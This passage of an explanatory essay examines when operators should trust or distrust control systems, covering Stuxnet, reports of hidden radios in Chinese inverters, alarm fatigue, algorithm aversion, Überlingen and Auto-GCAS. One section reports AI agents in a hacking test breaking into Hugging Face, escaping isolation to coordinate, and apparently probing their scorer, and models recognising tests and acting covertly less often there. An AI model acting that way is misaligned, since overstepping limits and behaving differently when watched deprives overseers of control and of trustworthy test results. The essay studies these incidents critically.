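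The designers of Stuxnet did intend harm. This malicious program, which security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Ralph Langner, a control-system security consultant, described in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) how it recorded readings from normal operation and replayed them to the operators during an attack. The operators could not learn the centrifuges' actual condition from their screens, however carefully they watched.

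Iran's engineers did have other evidence, since the centrifuges were breaking while the instruments showed nothing wrong. But the machines were fragile and often broke anyway, so bad parts or clumsy work could explain much of the breakage. David Sanger of the *New York Times* reported in 2012 that the attackers counted on this. A participant told him that the attackers wanted the engineers to feel stupid. Sanger also reported a rumour among international nuclear inspectors that the Iranians had come to distrust their instruments so much that they stationed people in the plant to radio back what they saw.

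From a control room, a replayed recording and a frozen display can look much the same, because both keep showing a normal picture while the process deteriorates. Whether the cause was sabotage or a software fault, an operator at Natanz or FirstEnergy needed a view of the equipment that did not depend on the suspect computer. She could have looked for one before knowing the cause. Intent matters more afterwards, when somebody has to decide whether repairing the fault is enough.

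### What investigators found in Chinese-made inverters

Inverters convert electricity from solar panels and batteries into the form that the grid uses. China makes most of them, and manufacturers can usually connect to them remotely for updates and maintenance. In May 2025, Reuters reported (in a story reprinted by TechCentral) that US experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese-made inverters. One source said that experts had also found such devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers.

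The evidence for this consisted of statements by two unnamed people. They did not name the manufacturers or say how many devices they had found, and Reuters could not establish how many products the experts had examined. Utilities normally use firewalls to stop inverters from communicating directly with China, and a hidden radio might get around one. One source called this a built-in way to destroy the grid. That claim concerns what the devices could do, and the story contained no evidence that anybody had installed them for that purpose.

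A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington accused critics of distorting and smearing China's infrastructure achievements. Huawei, the largest maker of inverters, declined to comment. The US Department of Energy said that manufacturers often failed to document what their products could do, and that undocumented functions might not be malicious. Schneier (2025) complained in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters* that the story had few facts and a lot of innuendo, and asked for named sources.

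The department then had its national laboratories inspect about 30 inverters. Groom, reporting for Reuters in February 2026, wrote that the laboratories found "no definitive evidence" of wireless functions added for malicious purposes. Two inverters differed from their documents, but the department judged the differences unintentional and harmless. pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices in Chinese solar inverters* (2026) gives a likely explanation: documents often list only the communication features the manufacturer has switched on. An undocumented radio may simply be a part the manufacturer uses in another version of the product.

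Finding no malicious device in 30 inverters does not rule out sabotage. If the 30 were chosen at random, the rule of three gives 95% confidence only that fewer than about 10% of all inverters contain such a device. The department did not publish its report, so outsiders cannot check how it chose them. An inspection also cannot show what a later software update will do.

A separate Danish case added to the alarm. A few days after the Reuters story, the trade body SolarPower Europe called for strict rules following the discovery of undocumented components in energy equipment imported into Denmark. In June, the trade group Green Power Denmark said the equipment had nothing to do with solar power or the American reports.

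Remote access is a worry even without hidden radios. In TechCentral's reprint, experts estimated that control of 3 to 4 gigawatts could cause widespread disruption in Europe, where inverters made in China serve more than 200 gigawatts of solar capacity. DW quotes a higher estimate of about 10 gigawatts, which is still less than 5% of that capacity. But some of the people raising the alarm had interests of their own. The 200-gigawatt figure came from the European Solar Manufacturing Council, and one of the starkest warnings came from an employee of SolarEdge, an Israeli competitor that could gain from a ban.

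In 2024, some inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States and displayed an error message. heise online's *Photovoltaics* reports that Deye said only a few inverters had shown a message and denied controlling them remotely. But according to BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan*, Sol-Ark, which sells Deye's hardware in the United States, said it had no control over Deye's actions, and inverters without an internet connection were expected to keep working. If Deye did shut the inverters down, a commercial dispute is a simpler explanation than an attack on the grid, but the owners lost their power supply either way.

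Outsiders can misuse the same access. pv magazine's *AI-enabled hacks expose remote shutdown risk in microinverters* (2026) reports that a security firm, Jakkaru, found a flaw in small inverters from AP Systems that could have let an attacker switch off tens of thousands at once. AP Systems fixed the flaw after Jakkaru reported it. In December 2025, hackers gained remote access to about 30 systems at Polish solar and wind sites, and PV Tech's *US considers ban on Chinese solar inverters* notes that the manufacturer was not behind the attack. DW knows of no case of anyone using Chinese-made inverters to shut down part of a European grid.

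On this evidence, grid companies had good reason to limit who can access their inverters, even without the Reuters story. The belief that Chinese manufacturers had planted secret radios was much less well supported in May 2025, and the inspection weakened it further. In July 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission restricted new foreign-made inverters that can communicate remotely. According to Mondaq's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters To The Covered List*, the restriction applied regardless of the producer's nationality, and its grounds included supply-chain risks and cyberattacks. The government could make this judgement about exposure without proving that any manufacturer meant harm.

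### AI agents that exceed their authority

Suspicion of an inverter is always suspicion of a person or an organisation. AI agents, which are programs that choose and carry out a series of actions to reach a goal, could also do harm that neither their maker nor an intruder intended.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they had exchanged messages and files on an unauthorised board. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after agents probed US government websites.

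These incidents are strong evidence that some agents do not stay within their limits, but much weaker evidence that agents are hostile. METR concluded that the agents' main motive appeared to be understanding how the test's scorer worked. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were taking part in a hacking exercise, and neither incident involved an agent running physical infrastructure. Nobody can apply the rate of misbehaviour in such a test to a program that advises grid operators.

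However, an agent can be dangerous in a control room without being hostile. If it will cross a boundary to find out how people score it, telling it to stay within that boundary is poor protection. An organisation that gave such an agent access to a grid would have reason to use separate safeguards, as railways rely on interlocking.

Testing an agent may not show how it will behave in use, because some models can recognise a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. The researchers trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. For OpenAI's o3 model, the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers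 found evidence that this awareness made covert actions less frequent.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.4% of tests, but recognises 80% of them as tests and never misbehaves in those. Its misbehaviour rate in the other 20% is then 2%, and an operator who uses the model for real work should expect a rate closer to 2% than to 0.4%. If the model recognised every test, she could not learn from the results how it behaves when it takes a situation to be real.

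The finding makes a clean test record weaker evidence about these models than about a relay. It does not show that the models were plotting against anyone, because many tests look artificial and a model may remark on this without planning to exploit it.

### Signs that justify suspicion, and how they mislead

An independent signal that contradicts the system is the most useful sign in these cases, because operators can act on it without knowing the cause. AEP's calls and the reported observers at Natanz were such signals. But a contradiction shows only that something is wrong, and the new signal may be the faulty one. In 1983, the satellites, which were an independent check on the radars, reported an attack that was not happening. An officer who always believed the instrument that reported danger would have confirmed the attack. The signals also have to be truly independent, because two displays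 that draw on the same altered data will agree.

A concealed function gives better grounds for suspecting people than for suspecting a fault, since somebody chose not to mention it. With the 737 MAX, the concealment was deliberate and Boeing stood to gain from it. The Department of Energy found two undocumented differences that look similar but were apparently innocent. If 2 of 30 ordinary inverters don't match their documents, a mismatch alone is weak evidence of malice. The evidence is stronger if the maker denies that the function exists, or if engineers find that the function can do something the product doesn't need.

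Nearly every vendor has access and a motive for sabotage, as does any government with power over a vendor, so their presence barely distinguishes a sabotaged system from a sound one. Focusing on them can also lead investigators to the wrong party. After the attack in Poland, investigators who looked only at the manufacturer would have missed the hackers. A list of who has access is more useful for deciding which connections to close than for detecting sabotage. Closing an unnecessary connection protects against both manufacturers and hackers.

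Suspicion seems especially reasonable when a system works properly under inspection and badly in use. A saboteur would want this behaviour, and people worry that AI models that recognise tests will show it. But a fault can produce the same pattern, as it did in FirstEnergy's alarm system. Diagnostics at 15:08 showed every process running, yet the operators still received no alarms. The IT staff had checked whether the program was running, not whether it produced alarms. Before concluding that a system is deceptive, engineers should make sure that their test measures what the operators depend on. Consistent behaviour does not prove that a system is trustworthy either, as the earlier example of the altered relay showed.

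The prospect of irreversible harm lowers the threshold for taking precautions, but it is not evidence that a system is faulty. Because a nuclear strike could not be undone, Petrov could reasonably refuse to confirm an attack that he thought might be real. This argument does not settle what to do when both choices could end in disaster.

FirstEnergy's operators faced this kind of choice after 15:42, when they and the IT staff discussed restarting the entire control system. They decided against it because the grid was already precarious and a restart would have left them with even fewer functions for an unknown time. They learned only that night that nothing short of a full restart would have restored the alarms. Their decision was defensible given what they knew. They could also have taken the safer option of telephoning MISO and AEP, which were still receiving accurate data from FirstEnergy's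 own computers, and asking for the status of its lines.

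## How can distrust make an essential service less safe?

People can have good reason to distrust a control system and still make matters worse by acting on their distrust. FirstEnergy's operators saw this danger when they decided against a full restart. In other cases people have silenced alarms, gone back to less accurate methods or followed one set of instructions over another. Distrust clearly contributed to the harm in some of these cases but was at most a small part of the cause in others.

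### What false alarms do to later ones

Designers usually set safety alarms to sound too often rather than too rarely, because missing a real danger tends to do more harm than a needless alert. Operators therefore hear many false alarms and may start to respond slowly or not at all, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Responding this way can be a bad mistake even when most alarms are false, as the earlier alarm calculation showed.

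*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* reports a laboratory experiment in which student pilots did a tracking task similar to flying while an alert helped them watch for other aircraft. As the alert became more prone to false alarms, the pilots complied with it less. They also tracked better, presumably because they interrupted the tracking task less often, so their lower compliance had a benefit as well as a cost.

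The crew of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon stopped some alarms from sounding. Gas from a well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded aboard the rig on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011), chief electronics technician Mike Williams described setting certain gas detectors to "inhibited" as standard practice. These detectors still reported gas to a control panel, but no alarm sounded. Williams testified that managers did not want false alarms to wake people at three in the morning (Claims Journal, 2010).

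gCaptain's *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW* points out that the bridge could still see a signal from an inhibited detector, and that crews use this setting where welding smoke or shower steam might trigger a sensor. Several gas alarms reached the bridge that night, but nobody there shut down the engines, which may have ignited some of the gas. The U.S. Coast Guard found that the crew had no training or procedures for when to shut them down. An immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosions around the engine rooms.

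Distrust of false alarms therefore explains why the general alarm was silent, but not why the bridge crew failed to act on the warnings they had. It is also unclear how many lives the general alarm would have saved. All 11 of the dead were last seen close to the first explosion, on or near the drill floor or in the mud pits, and waking people in their cabins might not have helped them. The Coast Guard still counted the bypassed alarms among the failings that made the disaster harder to prevent or limit.

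The best evidence against a general cry-wolf effect comes from working air traffic controllers. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) used radar tracks surrounding 497 conflict alerts at five control facilities to judge whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed course or height, and how quickly. They found that 47% of the alerts were false, but controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond to them late, and their aircraft did not lose safe separation more often.

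Five facilities are too few to rule out a modest effect, particularly if they also differed in traffic or staffing. But Wickens and colleagues also found that controllers often acted before the alert came, which plausibly explains the result. They were watching the traffic themselves, so they often already knew about the problem when a true alert came. The cry-wolf effect is probably most dangerous for people who depend entirely on the alarm, such as someone asleep on a drilling rig.

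False alerts are also far more common in some places than in that study. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings in en route control were nuisances. They based this partly on how often controllers responded, so they may have counted some true alerts that controllers wrongly ignored as nuisances. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports that in West African upper airspace, experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months to be false. Controllers who cope well when half of their alerts are false may not cope as well when nearly all of them are.

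### Giving up a better system after it makes a mistake

Operators who ignore an alarm usually still have it available, but people may also reject a system altogether after seeing it make mistakes, even if they would make more without it. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested this in five studies with 2,367 participants. In three studies, participants used application data to predict how well business students had done. In the other two, they predicted how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model predicted the same outcomes from the same data.

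In four of the studies, some participants first saw how the model performed on 10 or 15 cases, others saw how a person performed, and the rest saw both or neither. They then chose whether the model's predictions or a person's would determine their bonus. The person was usually the participant, but in one study it was someone else.

The model was the better choice every time, since people's predictions had 15 to 29% more error than the model's in the student task and 90 to 97% more in the airline task. Of the 741 participants who saw both perform, 610 (83%) saw the model do better. Yet participants who had seen both were less likely to bet on the model than those who had never seen it perform, in all four studies that allowed the comparison. The difference was still statistically significant in three of the four when the first group included only those who saw the model do better.

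People judged the model's errors more harshly than their own. In the first study, participants rated their confidence in the model's forecasts from 1 to 5. The average was 3.04 among those who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's results. Average confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 among those who had seen no results and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own, a difference that could be due to chance.

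Some of this lost confidence was a reasonable correction. In the larger airline study, the model ranked six of the 50 states exactly right. Participants who had seen no results expected it to get about 30, while those who had seen it perform expected about 15, which was still too many. They erred in turning to human forecasters, who ranked only about two states exactly right.

The aversion also had limits. In the same study, some participants thought the model more likely than themselves to make a perfect prediction. Among these, 55% of those who had seen the model perform and make errors still bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not seen it perform.

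Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found what looks like the opposite in *Algorithm appreciation*. Their main measure, weight on advice, is how far a person moves from her first answer towards the advice, as a share of the distance between them. In one experiment, 202 people guessed the weight of a person in a photograph, and all received the same advice of 163 pounds (the true weight was 164). The average weight on advice was 0.45 among participants who thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 among those who thought it came from other people. At those averages, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 152 in the first case and 149 in the second.

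People showed the same preference when predicting how songs would do in the charts and whether one person would find another attractive. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and the researchers wrongly expected people on average to prefer human advice.

People can prefer an algorithm's advice and still rely on it too little. In a further experiment, participants learned that the algorithm's advice drew on 314 people's estimates, while the human advice came from one person. They would have been most accurate if they had adopted the algorithm's answer completely (a weight of 1) and moved halfway towards the single person's (a weight of 0.5). On average, they gave the algorithm's advice a weight of only 0.34 and the person's only 0.24.

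Logg and colleagues explain that the two sets of results are compatible because their participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. In the earlier studies, participants who had not seen the model perform also tended to prefer it or were indifferent. Preference also depended on whose judgement the algorithm would replace. When Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without showing anyone past results, 88% of participants chose the algorithm over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves.

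Expertise may reduce reliance further. Logg and colleagues also tested 70 US national security professionals, who gave little weight to advice from any source. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of members of the public. However, that comparison used only three forecasts, and the advice for one of them was badly wrong.

All but one of the British signallers whom Balfe and colleagues observed left Automatic Route Setting (ARS) running, although the results above suggest that control room operators should be unusually likely to reject such a system. Operators are experts, have usually seen the system fail and compare it with their own skill. One reason the signallers kept using ARS may be that they did not face the all-or-nothing choice given to people in the forecasting studies. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) report in *Overcoming Algorithm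 Aversion* that people will use imperfect algorithms if they can modify them even slightly. Aversion is probably a greater danger where operators must either use a system as it is or turn it off.

### Why people who give up stop learning

Someone who turns a system off also stops seeing how well it works. Denrell and March (2001) call this the "hot stove effect" in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. People repeat what has gone well and avoid what has gone badly, so they may never retry an option that did badly at first by chance. They argue that this makes people and organisations look averse to risk and novelty even if they have no such preference.

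Suppose 100 operators start using a system that is right 95% of the time, and each stops using it after its first error. The chance of 50 correct results in a row is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so about 92 of the operators will have stopped within 50 uses. After that, they see no evidence that could change their minds. If they are right only 90% of the time on their own, abandoning the system has doubled their error rate from 5% to 10%.

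Their own records would also mislead them. An operator whose system fails on its fifth use has seen it succeed 80% of the time. If all 100 operators continued until their first error, the average success rate in their records would be about 84%, which is 11 percentage points below the true rate, even if every operator reported accurately what she had seen.

More patience would mostly solve this problem but create another. If every operator waited for 50 results and gave up only if fewer than 90% were correct, only about 4% would abandon the good system. But if the system were right only 70% of the time, operators who quit at the first error would stop using it after about three uses on average, while the patient ones would see about 15 errors before quitting. Denrell and March make the general point that protection against rejecting good options too early also makes people persist with bad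 ones.

On a power grid, 15 errors might be too many to accept. The operators could keep such errors from affecting the grid by having the system recommend actions without carrying them out, and comparing its recommendations with their own choices. They would continue to learn about the system while a person stayed in control.

Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to people who don't abandon an option completely but use it less when they think it inferior. Someone who overrates a system keeps using it and usually discovers its faults, whereas someone who underrates it collects less of the evidence that would correct her. For instance, a signaller who always steps in before ARS can route a late train never finds out whether it would have chosen well. Distrust may also spread to other functions of the same component, as it did in the milk plant, and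 she may then stop collecting evidence about functions that never failed.

This argument is theoretical, and its assumptions don't fully fit control rooms. Air traffic controllers, for example, share tips about their tools and cannot simply stop using them, so one controller's bad luck with a tool need not settle her opinion permanently. Distrust is more likely to persist when a whole organisation withdraws a system, as the Washington Metro did when it returned to manual driving, because nobody there then sees the system in daily use.

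### Two instructions over Überlingen

Distrust can also be dangerous when people who must act together follow different sources. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* reports that the collision killed 69 people on the Tupolev and the Boeing's two pilots.

Both aircraft carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which warns pilots of nearby aircraft and, if the danger grows, tells them to climb or descend. It works independently of controllers on the ground. The two aircraft were approaching each other at the same height, about 36,000 feet, and TCAS told the Boeing's pilots to descend and the Tupolev's pilots to climb.

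*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau BFU, reconstructs what followed. TCAS instructed the Boeing's pilots to descend 36 seconds before the collision, and they began to do so about two seconds later. The controller in Zurich, who had noticed the conflict too late, told the Tupolev to descend as well. Its crew followed his instruction and kept descending after TCAS had told them to climb. Thirteen seconds before the collision, the Boeing's crew reported their "TCAS descent" to Zurich. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, after each had descended about 1,100 feet.

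Either source of instructions alone might have kept the two aircraft apart. If both crews had followed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed while the other descended. Without TCAS, the Tupolev would have descended while the Boeing presumably stayed level, and they would probably have missed each other, though by less than the required distance.

The two immediate causes named by the BFU were the controller's late action and the Tupolev crew's descent against the TCAS instruction. The crew followed the controller, but that does not prove they distrusted TCAS. They may have trusted both and believed that the controller had the final say.

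The BFU found that the regulations and instructions for TCAS from international and national authorities, the manufacturer and the airlines were incomplete, not standardised and partly contradictory. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, national regulators and equipment makers had interpreted the required procedures differently. The BFU also blamed the management of the Swiss air navigation service, which had for years tolerated one controller working alone at quiet times of night while the other rested.

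The accident is therefore much better evidence about divided authority than about distrust. But it does show why distrust would be especially dangerous in such a system, because a crew that follows TCAS perfectly can still be in danger if the other crew believes the controller should take priority. Suppose one crew in ten would put a controller's instruction above that of TCAS. About 19% of encounters between two aircraft would then involve at least one such crew (1 − 0.9²). Most of those encounters would end safely, because the controller might give no instruction or the same one as TCAS.

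A second source of information, such as the calls to FirstEnergy's control room, can make a service safer if people have time to resolve a disagreement. But 36 seconds is very little time to decide which of two authorities to believe. The railway interlocking avoids this problem because it always overrides ARS. It can block an unsafe route but does not send the train elsewhere, so a signaller never has to choose between instructions from the two systems.

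### Telling caution from corrosive distrust

A signaller may set routes for late trains by hand because she has seen automatic route setting (ARS) handle them badly. This takes time, and she may sometimes choose worse routes than the software would have. Her caution is still reasonable if she would hand the task back after seeing good evidence that ARS had improved. Distrust becomes corrosive when it stops people from responding to evidence or from gathering it, and does more harm than it prevents.

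To tell the two apart, it helps to ask whether any obtainable evidence would change the person's mind, and whether anyone is still gathering it. Many of the 92 operators who gave up at the first error would probably return if they saw the system's next 500 results, but nobody is collecting those results. More inspections, on the other hand, might not persuade a manager who is sure that a vendor has rigged a relay, because she may take every clean inspection as proof that the vendor has hidden the sabotage well.

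Sabotage makes the test harder to apply. A clean record should not reassure an engineer who suspects that somebody has set a relay to fail on a particular day, but she should be able to name evidence that would, such as a comparison of the relay's settings with a trusted copy. If the vendor refuses to allow that comparison, she cannot get the evidence. Her distrust may then last indefinitely without being corrosive, and only the vendor can end it.

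The need to keep reviewing a decision to distrust a system also depends on how much harm the decision could do if it is wrong. A grid company that permanently closes a remote connection it never needed loses almost nothing, even if its original suspicion was wrong, so it has little reason to keep reviewing the decision. But silencing a gas alarm removes protection that could save lives. A crew might reasonably silence a detector that goes off whenever somebody takes a shower, as long as someone is responsible for finding out whether it would work properly in another place and for turning its alarm back on if it does.

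## What helps operators rely on a system as much as it deserves?

Improving the machine is often the best answer to distrust. A drilling crew, for example, would have less reason to silence a gas detector if shower steam didn't set it off. But operators still have to work with imperfect systems. Organisations can explain a system's errors, display its confidence in each answer, let operators see it fail during training, or have them regularly practise the work it does.

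A better test of such measures than whether operators trust the system more is whether they accept more of its correct advice and reject more of its wrong advice. Increased trust is a poor test because trusting a poor system more makes decisions worse.

### Explaining why a system makes mistakes

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students at Cameron University in Oklahoma used an automated aid to help them decide whether slides of military terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. At first the students considered the aid reliable. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had learned why an aid might err. Students who knew the reason trusted and relied on the aid more, even when it did not deserve their trust.

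An unexplained mistake could mean that an automated aid is unreliable everywhere. If people know the cause, they have less reason to doubt the aid where that cause is absent. But the explanation may also lead them to excuse errors that should worry them.

Suppose a person judges 80% of slides correctly without help, whether they show open ground or shadow. Her automated aid is right 95% of the time in open ground but only 45% of the time in shadow, and half the slides show each. The aid is right 70% of the time overall, so always following it would be worse than ignoring it. If she follows it on a random half of the slides, she will be right 75% of the time. An explanation that merely reassures her, so that she follows the aid on a random 80% of the slides, lowers her score to 72%. If she instead learns from the explanation that shadows cause the errors, she can follow the aid in open ground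 and her own judgement in shadow, and be right 87.5% of the time.

An operator might report more trust in the aid after either explanation, so a questionnaire could miss the difference. Trainers could instead show operators new cases and ask them to predict where the system will go wrong. This test would also show whether signallers who say they understand Automatic Route Setting (ARS) really do.

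### Showing how confident the system is

An explanation describes a system's errors in general, while a confidence display shows the estimated probability that a particular answer is correct. An operator can compare that estimate with the minimum probability that makes acting worthwhile.

In the earlier example, an alarm is true 9% of the time, a needless action costs 100, a missed event costs 500 and a check costs 20. With no further information, the operator should check every alarm, which costs 20,000 over 1,000 alarms. If a display marks 100 of those alarms as high confidence, and these include 80 of the 90 real events, she can check those 100 and ignore the rest. The checks then cost 2,000 and the ten missed events cost 5,000, for a total of 7,000.

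If the high-confidence alarms included only 40 of the real events, the same policy would miss 50 and cost 27,000, which is worse than having no display. The operator might not notice for a long time, because she no longer checks the low-confidence alarms. Somebody therefore has to compare the display with what happened, including for a sample of those alarms.

Confidence displays can change what people do. *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defenses* (2026) describes experiments in simulated security operations centres, where analysts look for real attacks among large numbers of alerts. Participants used an AI tool that sorted the alerts. The wording of its explanations and the frequency of its high-confidence alerts significantly affected their behaviour, and contributed to over-reliance or to lasting scepticism. A design that changes behaviour does not necessarily improve decisions.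 An analyst who becomes more sceptical may catch more of the tool's errors, or may only spend longer on alerts it had sorted correctly.

Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a proposal by Marot and others for a power grid assistant that alerts the operator in advance when its confidence in its own actions is low. The operator would then have time to study the grid before taking over, unlike the operators Bainbridge described, who had to respond to a sudden alarm. The assistant would not alert the operator when it is confident but wrong, as it might be in an emergency unlike anything in its training data.

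### Training on failures and practice by hand

Operators who have only seen a system work may not recognise when it fails. FirstEnergy's operators might have noticed sooner that their alarms had failed if they had practised with an alarm system that stayed silent while grid conditions changed.

The Cameron University studies suggest that operators need explanations for a system's failures, since unexplained errors led students to distrust good aids. Training can also give a false impression of how often a system fails. If a system fails once in 1,000 uses and an instructor puts five failures into 20 exercises, trainees see it fail 250 times as often as it does in service. The instructor should tell them the real rate and which conditions make failure more likely.

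Correcting errors may lower people's opinion of a system even if it performs no worse. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) had people review the output of a simulated program that found objects in pictures. Some only marked its answers as right or wrong, while others adjusted the boxes it had drawn around the objects. Those who adjusted the boxes thought the program was less accurate and trusted it less than people who made no such corrections. Every group thought the program became less accurate over time, although its accuracy never changed.

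In two further experiments, participants adjusted lists of the words most relevant to a text's topic, where the right choice is partly a matter of opinion. These adjustments did not reduce trust, and participants thought the program improved over time, although again it had not changed. Logging faulty recommendations is more like correcting the boxes than adjusting the word lists, so a grid operator who does it might come to underrate the tool. It would be sensible to show her the tool's full record alongside her list of errors.

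This complicates the earlier finding that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it. Operators may keep a system running because they can change it, but correcting it lowers their opinion of its accuracy.

Bainbridge recommended practice in manual control, which should preserve the skill an operator needs to take over. Practice also gives her an answer of her own to compare with the machine's. But it may make her more confident too, and the milk plant experiments suggest that she would then use the automation less. Using it less helps only where she performs better than the machine. If a signaller's confidence grows faster than her skill, she will overrule ARS more often and choose worse routes.

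Trainers could guard against this by comparing her choices in the simulator with those the software would have made. Leyli-abadi and colleagues propose a related idea called mirroring, in which an AI assistant shows an operator patterns in her decisions so that she can notice her biases. Both ideas should give her a more accurate view of her own ability without requiring her to trust the machine more. That view affects her reliance as much as her trust in the machine does.

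### A machine that takes the controls from a pilot

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control of a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground, pulls it up and returns control to the pilot. It is meant to save pilots who have become disoriented or lost consciousness under high acceleration. Pilots can switch it off, so it protects only those who are willing to leave it on.

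In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots about why they trusted or distrusted the system. The most important reason for trusting it was that it avoided false alarms. The designers' priorities, set in advance, were to do no harm, to avoid interfering with the mission and to prevent collisions, in that order. This order makes sense because the system can't prevent collisions if it annoys pilots so much that they switch it off.

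To learn when a recovery would annoy pilots, the developers had them fly towards terrain and pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which helped show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. From these flights, the developers worked out how late a recovery had to start for pilots not to call it a nuisance. The time between that point and the last moment at which the strongest pull-up would still clear the ground is called the "nuisance budget".

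A warning must come earlier than an automatic recovery, because the pilot needs time to react. Suppose pilots flying low usually pull up 1.5 seconds before the last safe moment. A warning that allows two seconds to react would sound on every such pass. An automatic recovery could begin with half a second left and would never interrupt a pilot who pulled up at the usual time. Auto-GCAS therefore largely avoids the trade-off between missed events and false alarms, but only because its designers let it act without the pilot's approval.

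The pilots also trusted the system because they had seen it work in flight tests. Two arrows on the display moved together as a recovery approached, so the pilots could anticipate it. The recovery was a wings-level pull-up at 5 g, which matched their training. Niedober, Cacanindin and colleagues (2014), who studied the engineers' side of the project, attribute its success partly to the close fit between the cultures of the engineers and the test pilots.

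The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from the aircraft's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. These are strong results for a system that pilots could have switched off, but they don't show whether pilots trust it too much. Lyons and colleagues worry that some pilots might fly more aggressively because they expect the system to save them, or use the arrows to judge how close to the ground they can go.

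The laboratory says Auto-GCAS can prevent 98% of crashes of this type. If so, pilots would have to get into such danger 50 times as often before the Air Force lost as many aircraft as it did without the system. But that figure is based on past accidents. If the system could prevent only 80% of the crashes that a riskier style of flying would cause, getting into danger five times as often would cancel the benefit.

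The interviews cannot settle this because they covered what pilots thought rather than how they flew. Test pilots also see far more recoveries than ordinary pilots. According to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*, researchers later extended the work to operational bases and a large survey.

### Advice in a grid control room

Auto-GCAS does one task, using a manoeuvre that every pilot knows. A grid operator may have many ways to solve a problem, so it is harder for her to judge whether a machine's advice is good.

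Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, tested a tool called ACAT in a simulated control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Grid operators routinely work out what would happen if any single line, transformer or generator failed. If the loss would overload other equipment or make the voltage collapse, they adjust the grid in advance. ACAT uses a neural network to recommend these adjustments. The study was mainly a trial of the method and had only one participant, so his reactions cannot show how operators in general would respond.

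He worked through seven scenarios with and without the tool. In five of them, his average trust in ACAT was between 1.7 and 2.3 on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 3.0 to 3.3 for the written operating procedures. He was slower with ACAT in four scenarios. He also made more extensive changes to the grid with ACAT in four, though not the same four. The researchers counted this against him because such changes cost money and can damage equipment.

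The tool may have helped in some of the others. In one easy scenario, he made smaller changes with ACAT than without it. He had worked with ACAT first, so he was not repeating an earlier solution. The researchers conclude that the tool improved his performance even though he did not trust it. They may be right, but he could have ignored its advice, so his better result with ACAT does not prove that he followed it.

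He had good reason to distrust ACAT. It identified locations by number, whereas operators know them by name, and he said interpreting its advice took longer than solving the problem without it. It too often recommended cutting off customers' power, which operators do only as a last resort, and it did not suggest switching lines or starting idle power plants. He solved every scenario without cutting anyone off. An operator out of practice at solving such problems might have accepted the advice, which is a good argument for manual practice.

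In another scenario with ACAT available, he found a complete solution on a practice console but left out a step on the main one because he was wrongly confident that he didn't need it. As a result, some equipment remained outside its limits.

ACAT would save operators time if it used the names they know, and better recommendations would give them a reason to rely on it. Explaining the neural network would not have solved the tool's main problems, and the researchers suspect that greater transparency is not enough to build trust.

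TenneT's GridOptions tool gives operators several plans to choose from, to discourage them from blindly accepting or rejecting its advice. That may work, but comparing plans could also take operators longer, or they could simply choose the first one. Researchers could test this by giving professional operators matched scenarios, some with one recommendation and some with several, and including cases where the tool is wrong. They would need to record how good each decision was and how long it took.

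### When other people's machines act

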